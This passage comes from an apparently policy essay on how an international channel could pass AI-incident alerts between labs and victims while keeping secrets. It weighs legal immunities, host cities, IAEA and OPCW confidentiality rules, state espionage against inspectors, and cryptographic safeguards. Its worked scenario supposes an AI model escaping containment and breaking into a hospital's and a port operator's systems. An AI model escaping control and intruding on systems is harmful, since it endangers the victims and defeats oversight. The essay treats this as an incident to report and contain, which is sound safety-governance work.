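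Suppose the lab in the specimen has given its access logs to such an agency, and the Brazilian hospital's insurer wants them for a lawsuit. The agency can refuse, but the insurer can still demand the lab's own copy, which has no immunity. Documents can also lose their protection when the agency sends them on. After the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985, Britain's House of Lords held that papers were no longer inviolable once the council's officers, acting with authority, had passed them to outsiders. A channel's operators should therefore assume that a court can obtain anything they forward to a hospital.

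Storing reports with a cloud company is another weak point. The 1947 convention protects an agency's property whoever holds it, but the agency can't object to a state's demand for the reports unless it knows about the demand. A secrecy order could stop the company from telling it, so the agency would do better to run its own servers.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government and forbids member states to try to influence them. Immunity also normally prevents a Swiss court from making a UN analyst testify about her official work. These rules protect staff less well against pressure from their own governments. In 2018 Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister who was also president of Interpol, disappeared on a trip home from France, and a Chinese court later convicted him of bribery. His international post did not protect him from his own government,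 though nothing public suggests that Beijing wanted Interpol's files.

A headquarters agreement applies these protections to a particular place. The host state typically promises to keep its officials out of the building, admit foreign staff and protect the organisation from intruders.

A private foundation or a forum run by AI companies normally has none of these protections. It can promise its members confidentiality in a contract, but it must still obey court orders, and police can search its office with a warrant. One advantage is that some laws, including the first ban in the French blocking statute, probably do not restrict sending information to a private association.

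Some private bodies also have legal immunities. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, is a Swiss foundation, but it has immunities under an agreement with the Swiss government. But governments and UN agencies sit on its board, so a club of AI companies would find it harder to justify the same treatment.

### New York, Geneva, Singapore and Shanghai

The choice of city matters most for a private association, because an intergovernmental body can negotiate much the same terms in many places. The last column of the table is partly an inference from laws that nobody has applied to an alert channel.

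| Seat | Intergovernmental body | Private association | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Treaties protect the UN. The president can grant other bodies immunities by order, and can withdraw them | American courts and agencies can demand its files | Washington controls visas, and a lab that briefs foreign staff may be making a deemed export |
| Geneva | Switzerland regularly grants immunities by agreement | Swiss authorities can search it, but foreign investigators need Swiss permission to act there | Foreign prosecutors can still ask Switzerland for legal assistance |
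| Singapore | The government can grant immunities by order | The police can search its computers | A port operator there is one of the specimen's victims, so the host might want the file |
| Shanghai | China can grant immunities by agreement, as it has for the New Development Bank | A foreign non-profit must register with the police authorities and find an official sponsor | Chinese staff remain subject to the National Intelligence Law |

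In 2019, the US Supreme Court weakened the legal protection that international bodies outside the UN have in New York. It held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that organisations relying on the main American immunity statute have only the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, which can be sued over their commercial activity. A channel that charged companies for its services might be open to such suits.

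Geneva is an especially attractive location because of Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code. The article punishes anyone who, without permission, acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil in a way reserved for public authorities. This can include gathering evidence for foreign court proceedings, even when a private lawyer does it. The penalty is up to three years in prison. In 2021 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department.

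Passing on a lab's voluntary warning would not be an official act, so Article 271 should not affect the channel's ordinary work. But if the European Commission ordered the channel to collect a victim's logs in Geneva, the staff could refuse because obeying might be a crime. An American judge might order disclosure anyway, as judges have often done despite the French statute. The article also does not deter spies who don't expect to be caught. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to other governments, which bought them partly because of Switzerland's reputation for neutrality.

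An office in Shanghai would have one practical advantage for the lab in Hangzhou. A report sent there would not leave China until somebody abroad opened it, so the lab could send it while officials decided whether to allow the export. The office's location would give an American lab a reason to send very little.

### How the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies treat industrial secrets

Two international bodies have long held information that companies and governments would rather keep to themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants as well as weapons sites. China and the United States belong to both.

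The IAEA's model agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to ask for only the minimum information it needs and to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, but it may give its Board of Governors specific details as far as the agency's work requires. It can also publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

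A state can also ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's own premises. The agency doesn't have to take a copy, as long as its inspectors can return to look again. The same method could work for the internal causes in the specimen (field 6). An outside expert could travel to Hangzhou, read the containment code there and report whether the lab's explanation was sound. This would take days at best. Under the IAEA's rules, the state also has to consent to each inspector, although the Board can take up the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections.

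The OPCW has a more elaborate system, with three levels of confidentiality based on how much damage a leak could do to a state, a company or the treaty itself (OPCW, 2017). The policy has nothing to do with AI, so the choice of the closest fields in the specimen is an inference.

| Level | Damage from a leak | Examples in the policy | Closest part of the specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on inspection results, routine confidential letters | A later summary of the incident |
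| Protected | Substantial | First detailed inspection reports, including incidents at facilities; unpublished production technology | Behaviour and trigger (fields 3 and 5) |
| Highly protected | Serious | Process diagrams, exact production settings, lists of customers | Victims, logs and internal causes (fields 4 and 6) |

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff see only the files they need for their work and, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not reveal which plant it came from. Employees sign a secrecy agreement that binds them until five years after they leave. A state must get at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about its territory. After a serious breach, the director-general can waive the employee's immunity so that a court can try the case. The organisation is not liable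 for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not expect compensation from it.

An alert channel could copy the need-to-know rule and the secrecy agreements fairly easily, and it could clear its staff in advance so that the 30-day notice did not delay an alert. But it would have to reverse the OPCW's default, which keeps even unclassified information inside the system unless someone specifically clears it for release. The protective steps in an alert have to go out at once.

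A bigger difference is that the confidentiality arrangements at the IAEA and the OPCW were not designed to keep a company's secrets from its own government. They can keep a Chinese chemical company's secrets from an American competitor. But both bodies receive their information mainly from governments or during inspections that governments have accepted, so a company's own government usually knows what the international body knows. Under a rule in the eCFR, an American nuclear company that wants protection for a document bound for the IAEA applies to its national regulator, which weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate.

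Classification doesn't always keep information from other governments either. The chemical weapons treaty entitles member states to certain declarations and reports, and the OPCW must supply them however highly it has classified them. The recipients must then protect them. An alert channel with governments as members would need an equally clear rule listing what members are not entitled to see. Otherwise, Washington might still be able to get the Hangzhou lab's logs when they were labeled "highly protected", and would only have to store them securely.

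### When states spied on inspectors

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on equipment and experts lent by governments. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to the commission's Baghdad office. According to a March 1999 *Washington Post* report, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they also hid antennas in the system to listen to Iraqi commanders. The commission reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the information they collected had nothing to do with its task.

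The White House and the State Department would not comment on that report, though the Clinton administration had confirmed a separate operation to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. CBS News also reported a claim by Scott Ritter, a former inspector, that a 1996 inspection team included nine CIA officials, but Ritter did not provide proof for all of his claims. The Arms Control Association thought the early reports might have fatally undermined the commission's credibility, which accusations of American interference had already damaged.

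The affair in Iraq shows that a government can exploit the equipment and staff it lends. It does not show that a government stole reports that others had sent in confidence, because the target was military communications. A UN panel recommended that the commission use UN employees instead of experts on loan where it could. Following that advice would be expensive for an AI alert channel, because people who can interpret a model's logs mostly work for AI companies or government institutes, and both can pay more than an international body.

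In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and tried to hack the OPCW from outside, using a hired car parked at the hotel next door. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) describes equipment in the boot for breaking into wifi networks, with an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was already running when Dutch officers stopped the men on 13 April. Lincoln Daily News reported that, according to the Dutch defence minister, they had not got into the OPCW's systems.

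Russia was a member of the OPCW and had a right to receive much of its information. But the organisation had been investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. Russia denies involvement in the poisoning. A member state unhappy with its official share of information may therefore try to take more. A capable host, helped by British intelligence, protected the OPCW from this when diplomatic passports and inviolable premises could not. A channel in Geneva or Singapore would also depend on its host's intelligence service to keep other intelligence services out.

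A state under IAEA inspection appears to have succeeded in obtaining the agency's confidential documents. In May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back a few years. He also indicated that the agency's documents included material from member states and its own assessments. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the IAEA had offered no proof.

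Reuters knew about the accusation because it had seen the IAEA's confidential report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* says Iran's ambassador complained that reports on Iran reached the media before the agency declassified them. The IAEA sends these reports to its member states, so a leak would be hard to trace to one reader. These cases don't show how often such bodies keep secrets, because kept secrets go unreported. They do suggest that a channel should not send dozens of governments anything that needs to stay secret for long.

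### Protecting a report with mathematics

Technical measures can reduce how much the channel has to protect. The simplest is to remove identities. The channel gives each lab a random number, keeps the list of names separately, and deletes the lab's name and the model's internal name before it forwards a message. This protects the source (field 2), and the same method can hide account names in the logs (field 4). Recipients may still guess the lab, because only a few companies build models that could break into a port. An exact time can also identify the incident to anyone who has heard about it, so the channel might send exact times only to the victims.

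Another option is to release only totals. At the end of a quarter, the channel could announce that its members had reported eleven escapes, four of which involved an unintended route to the internet. That would share some useful information about the trigger and the internal causes (fields 5 and 6) without describing any one lab's failure. However, a small count such as "one report from China" might identify the company. And if the channel published one total for all members and another for members outside China, anyone could subtract to get the Chinese figure. To reduce these risks, the channel could withhold counts below five or add small random errors. Totals would still come too late to help during an incident.

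For logs that the channel must keep, the lab can split the secret among several holders. It encrypts the file and divides the key so that no single holder can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The lab picks a random number, say 7, and draws the line

y = 42 + 7x.

One holder gets the point (1, 49), another gets (2, 56) and a third gets (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42, which is the key. A single holder can draw a line from their point to any value on that axis, so one point alone reveals nothing about the key. To ensure this, real versions use very large numbers and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. A curve with one more term requires three holders instead of two.

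The key to the file could be split among institutions in Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, China and the United States, with any three able to open the file. Neither China nor the United States could then read it alone, and even together they would need a third holder. This would suit the logs and the internal causes (fields 4 and 6). But three people would have to be available even in the middle of the night, and whoever opened the file with the rebuilt key could copy it.

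Some claims can also be checked without seeing the data. The lab can run its logs through a program that produces a short fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. An inspector who reads the logs in Hangzhou a month later can run the same program, and the result will differ if the logs have changed since the lab made the original fingerprint. This protects fields 4 and 6 while preventing the lab from changing its records undetected.

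A hospital has a different claim to check. It wants to know whether any of its accounts appear in the lab's logs, but it doesn't want to hand over a list of its staff, and the lab doesn't want to reveal the other victims. Fingerprints are not enough here, because anyone could guess likely account names and compare the results. A better method, called private set intersection, goes roughly like this:

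1. Both sides turn each account name into a number, using the same public rule.
2. The hospital raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and the lab raises its own to a secret power *b*, again in clock arithmetic, so that nobody can easily work backwards.
3. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
4. They compare the two lists. Since (n^a)^b = (n^b)^a, an account that both sides hold gives the same final number on each list.

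The hospital learns which of its accounts the model used and nothing about the university's. This protects field 4.

For the internal causes, a lab could use confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs a program on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The channel's program could examine the containment code and report only whether it had a particular weakness. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security, though they were considering how to protect models and code in general. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and Beijing might not trust an American one.

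All these methods start with a file that the lab already holds in readable form. In China or the United States, officials with the right legal powers could demand the original before an engineer encrypts it. If officials told the lab to leave something out, the fingerprint would show only that nobody had altered the incomplete file since the fingerprint was made. Cryptography can limit what the channel and its other members learn, but the sender would still be subject to its own government.

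### What an alert cannot keep secret

A more basic objection to all this protection is that people send alerts so that others will read them. The advice to close remote login (field 7) might have to reach thousands of hospitals within hours. One of them will forward it to a journalist, and intelligence agencies will read it too. A channel that tried to prevent this would fail and would also slow down the warning.

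The objection is right about the warning, but it applies less to the rest of the message. A hospital in Lagos can change its passwords without knowing which lab sent the advice or which port the model entered through. Computer security teams already separate information this way with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the forum that suspended Huawei in 2019. Red information is for the named recipients only, amber may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, green may circulate within the security community, and clear may go to anyone. The labels depend on good faith and have no legal force. In the specimen, the protective steps would be labelled clear, the general behaviour green or clear, and each victim's logs red.

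If the sender is hidden, recipients may ignore the message, particularly if it tells them to cut off remote access, and a prankster or a hostile state could send a false one. The channel's staff could state that a member lab sent the message and that they had checked the sender's identity. Recipients would then have to trust the channel instead of the lab, though they could still check the listed addresses for themselves.

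Some warnings have to leave out details for a while. If the model entered through an unknown flaw in a company's software, the channel could tell everyone to switch the product off, but it should not describe the flaw until the company had a fix. Confidentiality is also usually temporary. The network addresses are much less useful to an attacker once the victims have locked him out, so the channel could delete the logs when every victim confirmed that it had done so. A spy who broke in later would find very little, and the channel could truthfully tell a court that it no longer had the logs. It would need to adopt the deletion rule in advance, because destroying documents after a court has demanded them can itself be an offence.

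The sender's identity and the internal causes of an incident would need protection for longer, because a lab may worry for years about a competitor or a prosecutor learning why its containment failed. But hospitals need these details least, so the channel could often avoid collecting them.

### Looking for a body both governments trust

No existing organisation appears to combine immunity, a mandate to receive AI alerts from companies and the confidence of both Washington and Beijing. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closest on immunity. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes it as a treaty body, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation. It could therefore have inviolable archives if its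 members and China agreed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, the home of the specimen's hospital group, among the founders. But the United States is not a founder, the organisation is outside the UN system and its headquarters are in Shanghai, so an American lab's lawyers would see little reason to send it logs.

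The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the opposite problem. The United States helped found it, but China was not a founding member.

In September, the two governments agreed on a channel that connects them directly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares it in its headline to a nuclear hotline. A hotline has no independent staff or archive between the two governments, so each reads whatever the other sends. At the same summit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That habit might eventually make a shared body easier to accept, but the hotline itself offers a company no confidentiality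 from either government.

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need a body like the IAEA, with powers to inspect and audit them. The IAEA offers some precedent, since China and the United States both accept its rules on confidential information. But the proposal was mainly about supervising AI companies, and companies would find it harder to confide in a body that supervises them. Such a body would also face President Trump's objection to global rules on AI.

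A body that only passes on warnings would need less trust. It could be a Swiss foundation with a host agreement, its own servers, and equal numbers of board members acceptable to Beijing and to Washington. Labs would send it the protective steps and a general account of the incident, and would deal directly with victims about the logs. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this to either government, and each might still object to the other's choice of staff. An intelligence service that broke in would find mostly messages that hospitals had already received, along with the list matching each message to a lab.
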